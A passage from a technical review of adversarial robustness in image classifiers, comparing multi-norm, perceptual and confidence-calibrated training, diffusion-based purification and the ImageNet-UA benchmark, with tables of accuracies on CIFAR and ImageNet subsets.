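Attacks bounded by different norms are fairly similar to one another, and joint training gets harder when other kinds of attack are included. In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) trained networks on two pixel attacks (ℓ∞ and ℓ2) and five attacks that change an image's colours. The table shows results for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. ACE, one of the colour attacks, shifts colours consistently across the whole image.

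| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ACE | Mean of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avg | 73.5% | 7.3% | 24.3% | 30.3% | 25.6% |
| Noise generator | 71.7% | 4.7% | 16.4% | 30.3% | 22.6% |
| RAMP | 51.3% | 25.5% | 36.7% | 2.9% | 13.3% |
| TaFD | 76.9% | 13.6% | 33.8% | 37.4% | 31.9% |

Earlier methods protected mainly against one kind of attack. RAMP stayed accurate under ℓ∞ attacks but failed almost completely against ACE, while avg training and the noise generator did better against ACE but were weak against ℓ∞ attacks.

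Xie and colleagues explain the conflict through the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. To tell classes apart, the loss must change by some minimum amount along a useful direction u in pixel space. To ignore colour changes, it must not change at all along the directions that represent them. If u lies partly along these colour directions, the network can use only the remaining part of u, so it needs a larger gradient to get the same change in loss. In the ℓ2 case, if u is at 30 degrees to the colour directions, the usable part is half as long (sin 30° = ½) and the smallest sufficient gradient is twice as large. With a small budget ε, an ℓ2 attacker can raise the loss by about ε times the gradient's length, so this increase also doubles.

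The proof assumes small changes and complete insensitivity to colour, so it shows that a conflict can arise but not how large it would be in a trained network.

TaFD is designed to avoid the conflict by using different parts of the network for different attacks. A small classifier predicts which group of attacks an image belongs to from its mix of spatial frequencies, and the network then uses filters specific to that group. This raised the mean accuracy, but five of the seven attacks change colours, so the mean depends mostly on colour robustness. Xie and colleagues do not report union accuracy, but on CIFAR-100 it can be no higher than 13.6%, the accuracy under ℓ∞ attack.

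An attacker could also try to mislead the small classifier. When Xie and colleagues tested this, the attack often sent images to the wrong filters but did not lower accuracy. They suggest that pursuing two goals at once weakened the attack, so a different attack on the same weak point might do better.

A further experiment added warping and an attack that stays close to realistic images. Mean accuracy over five attacks on CIFAR-100 was 28.8% for TaFD and 23.1% for avg training. All five attacks were again in the training mix, so the results measure how well the network handles known types together and give no evidence about transfer to others.

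### A range of budgets

Training at one budget raises a similar but smaller problem. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at several ℓ∞ budgets and tested each network at all of those budgets with 20-step PGD. "Random budget" in the table means the training budget varied.

| Training budget | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
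|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |
| Random budget | 87.6% | 83.8% | 78.6% | 67.0% | 39.2% |
| Adjustable network | 93.9% | 87.5% | 80.5% | 66.4% | 45.2% |

Within a single norm, a larger perturbation budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, which is not generally true between norms. Training at the largest expected budget therefore covers the smaller ones too, but it lowers accuracy on clean images and under weak attacks. Training below the attacker's budget is riskier, and training at only 1/255 halved accuracy under attacks at 8/255.

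The adjustable network takes a budget as an extra input and uses it to rescale its internal features. It matched or beat the specialists in this table. A defender rarely knows how strong an attack will be, but Hou and Liu report that the network also works when the stated budget is wrong. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, a wide ResNet with the adjustment had 21.8% accuracy at 8/255, while one trained only at that budget had 39.6%.

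How defences rank also depends on the perturbation budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy over a range of budgets in four norms. On CIFAR-10, changing the ℓ2 budget moved 17 defences by at least five places in the AutoAttack ranking. On ImageNet, changing the ℓ∞ budget moved all ten models by at least two places. A defence that leads at the standard budget may therefore be a poor choice against smaller or larger perturbations of the same type.

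## Training for perturbation types not named in advance

Joint training needs a list of attacks, and a real attacker may use one that is not on it. The most direct alternative researchers have tried is to train against every change that looks small to a person. Other methods penalise the network for reacting strongly to small changes, reject doubtful images, or clean each image with a generative model before classifying it.

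### A distance based on what people notice

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) start from the set of all changes to an image that a person would not notice, which includes slight warps and faint pixel noise but not a visible sticker. They approximate this set, which nobody can compute exactly, with LPIPS, a measure of distance between images that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018.

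LPIPS passes both images through a neural network and compares the activations at several layers. At each position in a layer, the activations form a vector with one number per channel. LPIPS scales every such vector to length 1, which gives ĝₗ(x) for layer l. It then divides by the square root of the layer's width w times its height h, so that large layers do not dominate:

φ(x) = ( ĝ₁(x)/√(w₁h₁), …, ĝ_L(x)/√(w_L h_L) )

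d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

With AlexNet, L is 5 and the distance cannot exceed √10, or about 3.2. If the difference between two images spreads evenly over layers and positions, a distance of 0.5 means that matching activation vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.975, and a distance of 1 means a similarity of 0.9.

To check LPIPS against human judgement, Laidlaw and colleagues showed online workers pairs of images. For each pair, workers saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and the other image for a second, then said whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven attacks at three budgets each. Workers answered "different" for only 4.1% of pairs that were identical.

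The correlation between AlexNet's LPIPS distance and the share of "different" answers was 0.94. It was calculated from averages for each attack and budget, so it doesn't show that LPIPS predicts what people notice in a single image. The images all came from ImageNet-100, so the correlation wasn't measured on CIFAR-10.

The study also shows that some of the attacks were visible. At the medium budgets, workers noticed 11% of ℓ∞ changes and 42% of recolourings. They noticed 27% of the changes made by the strongest LPIPS attack at a budget of 0.5, and 45% at a budget of 1.

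### Attacks and training within an LPIPS budget

PGD is awkward to use here because the allowed set has no simple shape. Laidlaw and colleagues built one attack that imitates PGD and finds the best direction at each step by approximately solving a very large linear system. Their stronger attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), replaces the hard limit with a penalty. It looks for the image x̃ that maximises

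M(x̃) − λ · max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε)

M is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. The penalty is zero when the distance is within the budget ε, and otherwise it is λ times the excess. For example, if ε is 0.5, the distance is 0.7 and λ is 10, the penalty is 2. LPA starts with λ at 0.01 and multiplies it by ten after each round that ends outside the budget, for up to five rounds. If the image is still outside, a final step brings it back within the budget.

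Perceptual adversarial training uses the same min-max objective as ordinary adversarial training, with an LPIPS limit in place of a pixel limit. For each batch, the program does the following:

1. It finds the images that the network currently classifies correctly without an attack.
2. It runs a fast version of LPA on those images, raising λ from 1 to 10 over ten steps.
3. It updates the network on the resulting images with their true labels.

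The distance can be computed with a fixed AlexNet or with the network being trained. In the second case, the set of allowed perturbations changes as the network learns.

The fast attack skips the final step that pulls an image back within the stated budget, so training images can exceed it. When Laidlaw and colleagues added that step on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the union of four attacks fell from 21.9% to 5.8%, about the same as training without the step at a budget of 0.4 instead of 0.5. Attacking every image, including those the network already gets wrong, raised union accuracy to 26.8% but cut clean accuracy from 82.4% to 74.5%.

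### Results on CIFAR-10

Laidlaw and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in each of these ways. They tested each model with AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 1 (twice the usual one), and with 200-step gradient attacks for warping and recolouring. The union covers these four attacks. The last column gives accuracy under LPA at a budget of 0.5.

| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Warping | Recolouring | Union | LPA |
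|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0% |
| ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Warping | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% | 0% | 0% |
| All four, avg | 86.8% | 39.9% | 39.6% | 20.3% | 64.8% | 14.7% | 1.1% |
| All four, max | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
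| Perceptual, own distance | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet distance | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

The ℓ∞-trained network fails on the union mainly because of warping. Perceptual training raises accuracy under warping from 4.8% to 64.5%, but lowers accuracy under ℓ∞ attack by 20 points. The network with the highest union accuracy is also 15 points less accurate on clean images than the ℓ∞-trained one.

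At nearly equal clean accuracy, perceptual training and max training performed about equally well against the union of the four attacks. The perceptually trained network that computes its own distances scored 21.9%, and the max-trained network scored 21.4% with slightly higher clean accuracy. However, perceptual training used none of the four attacks and took about a quarter of the training time.

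Perceptual training even beat direct training on warping, with 64.5% accuracy against 53.9%. Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that perceptual training exposed the network to larger warps than the test used. When they trained another network directly on warps with double the test budget, it reached 76.1% accuracy under warping. The comparison at the standard budget therefore overstates the advantage of perceptual training.

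### Results on ImageNet-100

On larger images, the gain comes with little or no loss of clean accuracy compared with ℓ2 training. The union here also includes JPEG-space attacks, which brings the total to five, and all budgets are the medium ones from the human study.

| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
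| ℓ2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| All five, random | 78.6% | 38.3% | 26.4% | 61.3% | 1.4% | 32.5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Perceptual, own distance | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet distance | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

The ℓ2-trained network and the perceptually trained network that uses AlexNet distances have almost identical accuracy on clean images and under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and JPEG attacks. Perceptual training adds 16 points under warping and 10 under recolouring. This is the clearest evidence that training with an LPIPS budget protects against more perturbation types than training with a pixel budget, at similar clean accuracy. But Laidlaw and colleagues did not run avg or max training on ImageNet-100 because both required too much computation, so the comparison lacks the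 strongest competitors from CIFAR-10.

Perceptual training also helped with random distortions. Relative corruption error measures how far a network's error rises above its clean error, relative to the same rise for AlexNet, so a loss of clean accuracy doesn't count against a network. On ImageNet-100, this error was 0.37 after perceptual training with the network's own distance, 0.41 after ℓ2 training and 0.55 after ordinary training. On weather effects alone, perceptual training did better than ℓ2 training (0.60 against 0.71) but worse than ordinary training (0.56).

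### Whether the test attacks were unforeseen

Laidlaw and colleagues describe their method as generalising to unforeseen perturbation types. Dai and colleagues dispute this because LPA is the strongest attack in the tests and the LPIPS set contains a large part of the other attacks. Under Dai and colleagues' strict definition, an attacker who can make only slight warps would not count as unforeseen.

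The evidence on containment is mixed. On ImageNet-100, LPA also fooled the network on nearly all the images that ℓ2 or warping attacks could break, but this overlap in vulnerable images doesn't show that the attacks' perturbation sets also overlap. On CIFAR-10, the four test attacks produced images at an average AlexNet distance of 1.13, slightly above the budget of 1 used to train the network that scored 27.8%. Since the training attack could also exceed this budget, most test images were probably close to what the network had trained on. With the other perceptual network, the average distance of the test images exceeded the training budget by 76%, and union accuracy was still 21.9%.

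If the wide LPIPS set used in training already contained slight warps, protection against them is weak evidence of protection against attacks outside that set. This matters for judging transfer, but not for a developer who wants protection against slight warps.

The LPA results are a more serious problem. The best CIFAR-10 network kept only 9.8% accuracy at an AlexNet budget of 0.5, even though it was trained against the same type of perturbation at a budget of 1. On ImageNet-100, no network kept more than 2.4%. A network that resists warping, recolouring and pixel attacks one at a time can therefore still be vulnerable to other changes that are about as visible.

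Results under perceptual attack also depend on which network the attacker uses to measure distance. The ImageNet-100 network trained with its own distances kept at least 39.6% accuracy when the attacker also used them, but 2.4% when the attacker used AlexNet's. Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the budget for the AlexNet attack because AlexNet's distances are about twice as large. If doubling the budget roughly corrects for that difference, much of the network's robustness was specific to attacks that use its own distances.

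### Penalising variation

Variation regularisation, which Dai and colleagues based on their bound, adds a penalty to the loss of adversarial training when two versions of an image within the training type produce different features. The network is trained to minimise

average of [ max over x′ ∈ S(x) of L(f(x′), y) + λ · max over x′, x″ ∈ S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂ ]

S(x) is the set of training perturbations of x, f is the classifier, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the main experiments, the features h are the raw class scores. The program estimates the second maximum by running PGD on two copies of the image at once to push their scores as far apart as possible.

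The tests use the strict definition, so an image counts as robust to warping only if it also resists the training attack. To count in the last column of the table, an image must resist the training attack, larger ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes, warping and recolouring.

| Dataset, network and training type | Penalty | No attack | Training type | With warping | With all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ℓ2 | No | 88.5% | 66.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
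| | Yes | 85.2% | 67.4% | 34.4% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | No | 82.8% | 47.5% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| | Yes | 72.9% | 48.8% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10, ℓ∞ | No | 85.9% | 49.9% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| | Yes | 72.7% | 49.9% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| ImageNette, ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | No | 80.6% | 49.6% | 34.3% | 25.7% |
| | Yes | 78.0% | 50.8% | 42.4% | 31.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | No | 54.9% | 22.7% | 4.0% | 2.4% |
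| | Yes | 49.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% | 3.5% |

The penalty raised union accuracy in every case and left accuracy on the training type unchanged or slightly higher, but it lowered clean accuracy by up to 13 points on CIFAR-10. It also did not improve accuracy against every attack. For the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under an ℓ2 budget of 1 was 24.9% without the penalty and 24.4% with it. The ℓ∞ attack fooled that network on every image where recolouring did, so including recolouring in the union did not lower union accuracy.

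The penalty works better with perceptual training. Dai and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet distances and tested them on the same attacks as Laidlaw and colleagues. Setting the penalty's weight, λ, to zero gives plain perceptual training.

| LPIPS budget | λ | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Warping | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 86.6% | 38.8% | 44.3% | 5.8% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
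| 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.1% | 31.4% | 37.1% | 44.9% | 24.9% | 29.7% |
| 1 | 0 | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 72.5% | 29.4% | 35.1% | 61.8% | 28.8% | 30.8% |

At the smaller budget, the penalty raised union accuracy from 2.1% to 24.9% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points. The resulting network outperformed max training on both measures. Its union accuracy came within three points of the best plain perceptual network's, and its clean accuracy was 13 points higher.

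The improvement under LPA is harder to judge. At the larger budget, LPA accuracy tripled while accuracy under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks rose by less than two points. LPA follows gradients, and a penalty that flattens the class scores could make those gradients less useful, so a gradient-free LPIPS attack would help test whether the improvement is real. Dai and colleagues note that the penalty slows training.

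### Rejecting doubtful images

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, suggest that adversarial training transfers poorly to other perturbation types because it trains the network to be highly confident on attacked images. That confidence can't sensibly extend in every direction beyond the perturbation sizes used in training, because larger changes eventually lead to images of other classes. Low confidence is easier to extend, so their method trains the network to become less confident as a perturbed image gets further from the original, and rejects images on which the network's confidence is low.

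Half of each training batch consists of clean images with their normal labels. On the other half, an ℓ∞ attack looks for the change δ that gives some wrong class the highest confidence. The label for the attacked image is a mixture:

target = κ · (correct label) + (1 − κ) · (equal probability for every class)

κ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))¹⁰

When a perturbation uses a tenth of the budget, κ is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, so with ten classes the target probability for the correct class is 0.41. At the full budget, the target probability is 0.1 for every class.

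After training, Stutz and colleagues set a confidence threshold that keeps 99% of the clean images the network classifies correctly. They then measure

error = (images with an allowed version that is wrong and passes the threshold) / (images with any allowed version that passes the threshold)

If 900 images have a version that passes, and the attacker finds a confident wrong answer for 450 of them, the error is 50%. A rejected attack doesn't count as an error. Standard robust accuracy requires the network to label every allowed version of an image correctly, so subtracting these errors from 100% does not give comparable figures.

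This difference is large in practice. On SVHN the threshold was about 0.6, and the training target falls below 0.6 at a tenth of the perturbation budget. An attacker who only wants the system to refuse service could succeed with very small changes, and the error rate would not reflect these refusals.

The table gives errors on CIFAR-10, so lower is better. All the networks could reject images. The first and third were trained only on ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.03. MSD was trained on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes, but its ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets, 0.5 and 12, were smaller than those in the test.

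| Training | Clean error, no rejection | ℓ∞ 0.03 | ℓ∞ 0.06 | ℓ2 2 | ℓ1 24 | 10 pixels | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 19.4% | 59.9% | 90.3% | 98.3% | 98.0% | 72.3% | 79.6% |
| MSD | 18.4% | 53.2% | 89.4% | 88.5% | 68.6% | 39.2% | 82.6% |
| Confidence-calibrated | 10.1% | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% | 58.8% | 23.0% | 66.1% |

Confidence calibration roughly halved the error under ℓ2 attack and kept clean error close to an ordinary network's 8.3%. It did worse than adversarial training on the perturbation type used in training, and gave almost no protection when the ℓ∞ budget doubled. On SVHN, its error at the doubled budget was 53.1%, compared with 87.1% for adversarial training.

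Stutz and colleagues explain their method's better clean accuracy with an example of two points that are exactly ε apart and have different labels. Standard adversarial training trains the classifier to give contradictory labels where the sets of allowed perturbations around the two points overlap, so it gets one of the points wrong. Their method trains the classifier to give an uncertain prediction at distance ε, so it can classify both points correctly.

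They tested the method thoroughly for its time, with up to seven attacks for each norm, most of them designed to maximise confidence in a wrong class. The measured error depended on the number of attempts. On SVHN, the calibrated network's error was 23.6% under the strongest single attempt and 39.1% in the worst case over 84 attempts. For a network trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Because the calibrated network is harder to attack, its true error is more likely to be well above the measured one.

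### Cleaning images before classification

Adversarial purification leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a generative model in front of it. The usual choice is a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced a method called DiffPure. It first mixes the incoming image x with random noise z:

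x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z

The diffusion model then removes the noise, and the classifier labels the result. With α at 0.9, and colour values running from −1 to 1 as is standard for diffusion models, the noise has a standard deviation about five times the usual ℓ∞ limit on perturbations, so it hides small perturbations but leaves large shapes visible.

Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked images steadily more alike. But the noise also erases what the picture shows, so the amount has to be a compromise. The argument is most convincing for faint local changes. A recolouring or a smooth fog alters the large-scale structure that purification is meant to preserve, so there is less reason to expect the noise to remove such changes.

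The diffusion model trains only on clean images, so every perturbation type is held out. Nie and colleagues report robust accuracy up to 36 percentage points higher than that of adversarial training designed for unseen types. Because purification holds out every type, some papers on it use "unseen" very loosely. *MimicDiffusion* (2023), for example, applies the label "unseen threats" to a test with ordinary ℓ∞ changes of 8/255.

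### Purifiers under stronger attacks

An attacker who knows about the purifier needs the gradient through the whole purification process. This process may have hundreds of denoising steps, and computing the gradient through them may take more memory than a graphics card has. The noise also differs on every run, so the attacker must average gradients over many random draws. Early evaluations used shortcuts such as backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which computes the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and is exact only if the numerical solver is exact.

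In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) computed gradients directly. When memory ran out, they used a version of the purifier with fewer denoising steps. They ran 200 steps of PGD and averaged 20 random draws per step. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Purifier | Accuracy under BPDA | Lowest accuracy with direct gradients |
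|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| DISCO | 47.2% | 0% |

DiffPure's accuracy had been 74.4% when the attack used gradients from the adjoint method. AutoAttack was also too weak, leaving accuracy at 63.6% even with the better gradients. *DiffAttack* (2023) used a different attack to cut DiffPure's accuracy from 70.6% to 46.9%, almost the same figure that Lee and Kim reported. *ADBM* (2024) also found the original tests insufficient and re-tested DiffPure with full gradients.

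*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why BPDA does so badly here. Blurring and JPEG compression return an image close to the original, so treating them as doing nothing is a fair approximation, but diffusion purifiers make large, structured changes even to clean images. The paper also finds that purification rarely restores the original image and more often smooths the perturbation into a consistent direction.

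DiffPure lost its lead over adversarial training on ℓ∞ attacks when the attacks used direct gradients. An adversarially trained network of the same size scored 63.4% under AutoAttack. Purification still transfers well between norms. Lee and Kim designed a purifier that repeats purification eight times with gradually more noise. With one setting, it had 90.2% clean accuracy, 55.8% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack and 83.6% under ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5. The very large ℓ∞-trained network that Croce and Hein later fine-tuned had scored 66.9% at the same ℓ2 budget. These tests cover only the two norms, so they don't show how much of the gain that Nie and colleagues claimed would hold up for warping.

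Combining the two defences by putting a purifier in front of a strong adversarially trained network lowered the network's ℓ∞ accuracy from 69.0% to 58.2% with moderate noise and to 53.0% with more noise. Nie and colleagues had found that the combination improved accuracy, but they tested it with the weaker adjoint gradients.

Recent papers on purifiers report much higher accuracy, but the results still depend as much on the attack. *PurSAMERE* (2026) removes the randomness, gives the attacker the random seed, and reports 69.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 39.2% for the best earlier method. But its attack takes 20 steps with BPDA gradients, the approximation that overstated DiffPure's accuracy by 35 points. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes a way to compute exact gradients with memory that does not grow with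 the number of purification steps, which removes the main reason for approximating them.

*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent claim of robustness to unseen norms. Its purifier uses a model that fills in hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. Adversarial changes disturb the relations between patches and make the reconstruction worse, so the purifier adjusts the image in small steps to improve the reconstruction. The most robust version is also fine-tuned on ℓ∞ attacks, so ℓ1 and ℓ2 are the held-out types. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy with budgets of 12 for ℓ1 and 1 for ℓ2.

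| Purifier | ℓ1 | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 49.6% | 63.3% |
| AMRM-Pure, fine-tuned | 65.1% | 73.6% |

Clean accuracy was 93.1% and ℓ∞ accuracy was 62.1%. Classifiers trained on ℓ∞ perturbations are usually less than 10% accurate at this ℓ1 budget, so even DiffPure's 44.3% would be a large improvement in transfer.

The attack used 200 PGD steps, with 20 random draws per step and gradients that Dou and colleagues describe as exact. It is much stronger than BPDA, under which the same purifier scored 85.4%. However, each purification step uses only the sign of a gradient, and the sign function is flat almost everywhere, so even an exact gradient can fail to reflect how a change to the image would alter the correction. An attack that replaces the sign with a smooth function might find more failures. The reported ℓ2 accuracy at the same budget also varies between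 tables, from 69.6% to 75.5%, and the sample of 512 images leaves a margin of error of about four points either way.

Purification also shifts computation from training to use. On one graphics card, DiffPure took 12 seconds to process a batch of 32 CIFAR-10 images, and the fine-tuned AMRM-Pure took 30.

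## Surveys of many trained models

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks that researchers trained for one experiment, usually a few at a time. A survey collects many existing networks and runs the same held-out attacks on all of them. Public collections make this practical. *RobustBench* (2020), for example, offered more than 80 robust models for download.

A survey covers more architectures and training methods than a grid, so it can show whether a pattern holds widely. It can't identify the cause, because two published models usually differ in architecture, data, augmentation and length of training, and any of these differences could explain why one withstands warping better.

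### How ImageNet-UA works

In 2023 Kang and colleagues, now with Maximilian Kaufmann as first author, published a much larger version of ImageNet-UA, their benchmark of unforeseen attacks. It has 19 attacks, 18 of them new. Eight count towards the core score, and developers can use the other 11 to tune their defences.

Each attack is a function A that combines an image x with a set of hidden variables δ:

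x′ = A(x, δ), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The limit applies to δ, measured in ℓ2 or ℓ∞, and PGD searches for the δ that most raises the classifier's loss. The wood attack feeds δ into sine waves that draw concentric rings over the picture. In the snow attack, δ sets the brightness of each flake, and in the pixel attack, how far each square block fades into its average colour. The glitch attack shifts the colour channels within horizontal bars, and the kaleidoscope attack overlays coloured polygons. The other core attacks are JPEG-space changes, elastic warping and Gabor noise.

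Random search is a poor substitute for gradient search here. Random search with 1,000 tries per image left accuracy at 74.1%, while gradient search cut accuracy to 7.2%.

The core score is mean accuracy over the eight attacks at medium strength. Unlike the earlier UAR metric, it does not adjust for how hard each attack is to resist.

Kang and colleagues also checked that people could still recognise the attacked images, using pictures from a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Four raters labelled each picture, and the majority answer was right for 95.4% of clean images and about 91% of attacked ones. Accuracy was lowest for the glitch attack, at 80.2%, with 16% of images judged corrupted or ambiguous. Unrecognisable images can therefore explain only a small part of the classifiers' errors.

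### Scores with and without adversarial training

The table shows some of the results. The ℓ∞ column gives accuracy under PGD at 4/255, and the last four columns show individual attacks from the core set.

| Network and adversarial training | No attack | ℓ∞ | Core score | JPEG | Warping | Kaleidoscope | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 76.1% | 0% | 1.6% | 0% | 4.4% | 0% | 0.1% |
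| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 11.8% | 0.7% | 15.6% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 11.9% | 0.3% | 15.4% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-L, none | 87.3% | 0% | 19.2% | 0% | 39.1% | 16.1% | 4.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 39.0% | 23.8% | 2.5% | 30.2% |
| ViT-B, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 52.6% | 26.3% | 8.1% | 27.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L, none | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.3% | 42.6% | 46.2% | 14.2% |

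(Another table in the paper gives 8/255 as the ConvNeXt-B's training budget and 27.7% as DINOv2's ℓ∞ accuracy. The appendix confirms 15.3% for DINOv2.)

Both kinds of adversarial training improve a ResNet-50's core score, as in the earlier grids. ℓ2 training, which Kang and colleagues recommend as the stronger baseline, scores higher here only because of the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, the ℓ2-trained network averages 10.2% and the ℓ∞-trained one 10.4%.

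DINOv2 has the highest core score. It is a vision transformer that learned from a large, curated set of unlabelled images, without adversarial training. The ℓ∞-trained ViT-B has nearly the same score but different weaknesses. DINOv2 is much better against warping and kaleidoscope, and the ViT-B is better against JPEG and snow.

DINOv2's score may also be too high. Its accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD fell only from 16.7% at a budget of 2/255 to 14.4% at 8/255, while that of the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 fell from 46.8% to 23.9%. Accuracy that barely falls as the budget quadruples is a sign of gradient masking. Two attacks from AutoAttack reduced DINOv2's accuracy to 0% at every budget, but at 4/255 they lowered the ResNet-50's only from 38.9% to 33.8%. Kang and colleagues report this check only for ℓ∞ changes. The eight core attacks also rely on ordinary PGD, so masking could account for part of the 27.7%.

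The benchmark also measures accuracy under random and worst-case versions of the same distortions. With random values of δ, an ordinary ResNet-50 was 55.2% accurate and the ℓ2-trained one was 43.2% accurate. When δ was optimised to cause errors, their accuracies were 1.6% and 13.9%, respectively. Adversarial training can thus lower accuracy under a random distortion but raise it when an attacker controls the same distortion. Unlike the earlier evidence on snow, this comparison uses the same datasets and networks for both versions.

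### Pretraining, augmentation and data

ConvNeXt-V2 differs from the original ConvNeXt mainly in being pretrained on unlabelled images and having a new normalisation layer. Comparing the two at equal size is closer to a controlled experiment than most comparisons in the survey.

| Parameters | ConvNeXt core score | ConvNeXt-V2 core score |
|---|---|---|
| About 28 million | 5.1% | 9.8% |
| 89 million | 9.7% | 14.9% |
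| 198 million | 10.6% | 19.1% |

Clean accuracy differed by at most 1.5 points within each pair, so better recognition of ordinary images explains little of the gain. However, pretraining and the normalisation layer changed together, so either could be responsible.

Some data augmentation also helps. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another, raised an ordinary ResNet-50's score from 1.6% to 6.1%. A combination of AugMix and DeepAugment, which was designed for random distortions, reached only 1.8%.

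On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, Kang and colleagues combined ℓ∞ training with PixMix, which blends training images with fractals and other patterned pictures. This raised the core score from 37.3% to 45.1% at a training budget of 4/255, and from 41.4% to 47.4% at 8/255. Clean accuracy also rose by two to three points, making this one of the few changes to ℓ∞ training that improved both measures. PixMix without adversarial training had a core score of 15.0%, though on a smaller network.

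Generated images also seem to help. An ℓ∞-trained network scored 41.5% with CIFAR-10's own images and a training budget of 8/255, while one trained with 50 million generated images and a budget of 4/255 scored 51.5%. The smaller budget probably doesn't explain the gain, because in the PixMix experiment the network trained at 4/255 without PixMix scored four points lower than the one trained at 8/255.

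The gain from training on several norms is harder to judge. Kang and colleagues report that the noise generator of Madaan and colleagues raised the CIFAR-10 score from 21.4% to 51.1%. The 21.4% comes from one ℓ2-trained network, and an ℓ∞-trained network in the same table scored 39.8%. Elsewhere in the paper, an ℓ2-trained network scored 45.8%. Measured against that network, the gain would be about five points instead of about 30. The network trained with the noise generator has the same clean accuracy, 88.9%, as a published version trained with extra images. If it is that version, some of the remaining five points may come from the extra images.

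Kang and colleagues applied perceptual training to ResNet-50s on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, which scored 26.2%. Adding the variation penalty raised the score to 29.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 69.4%. The best pixel-trained baseline scored 22.6% according to the paper's text and 25.0% according to its appendix, so perceptual training alone added between 1.2 and 3.6 points. The advantage of perceptual training was much larger in the original tests, where LPIPS distances covered more of the held-out attacks.

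### MultiRobustBench

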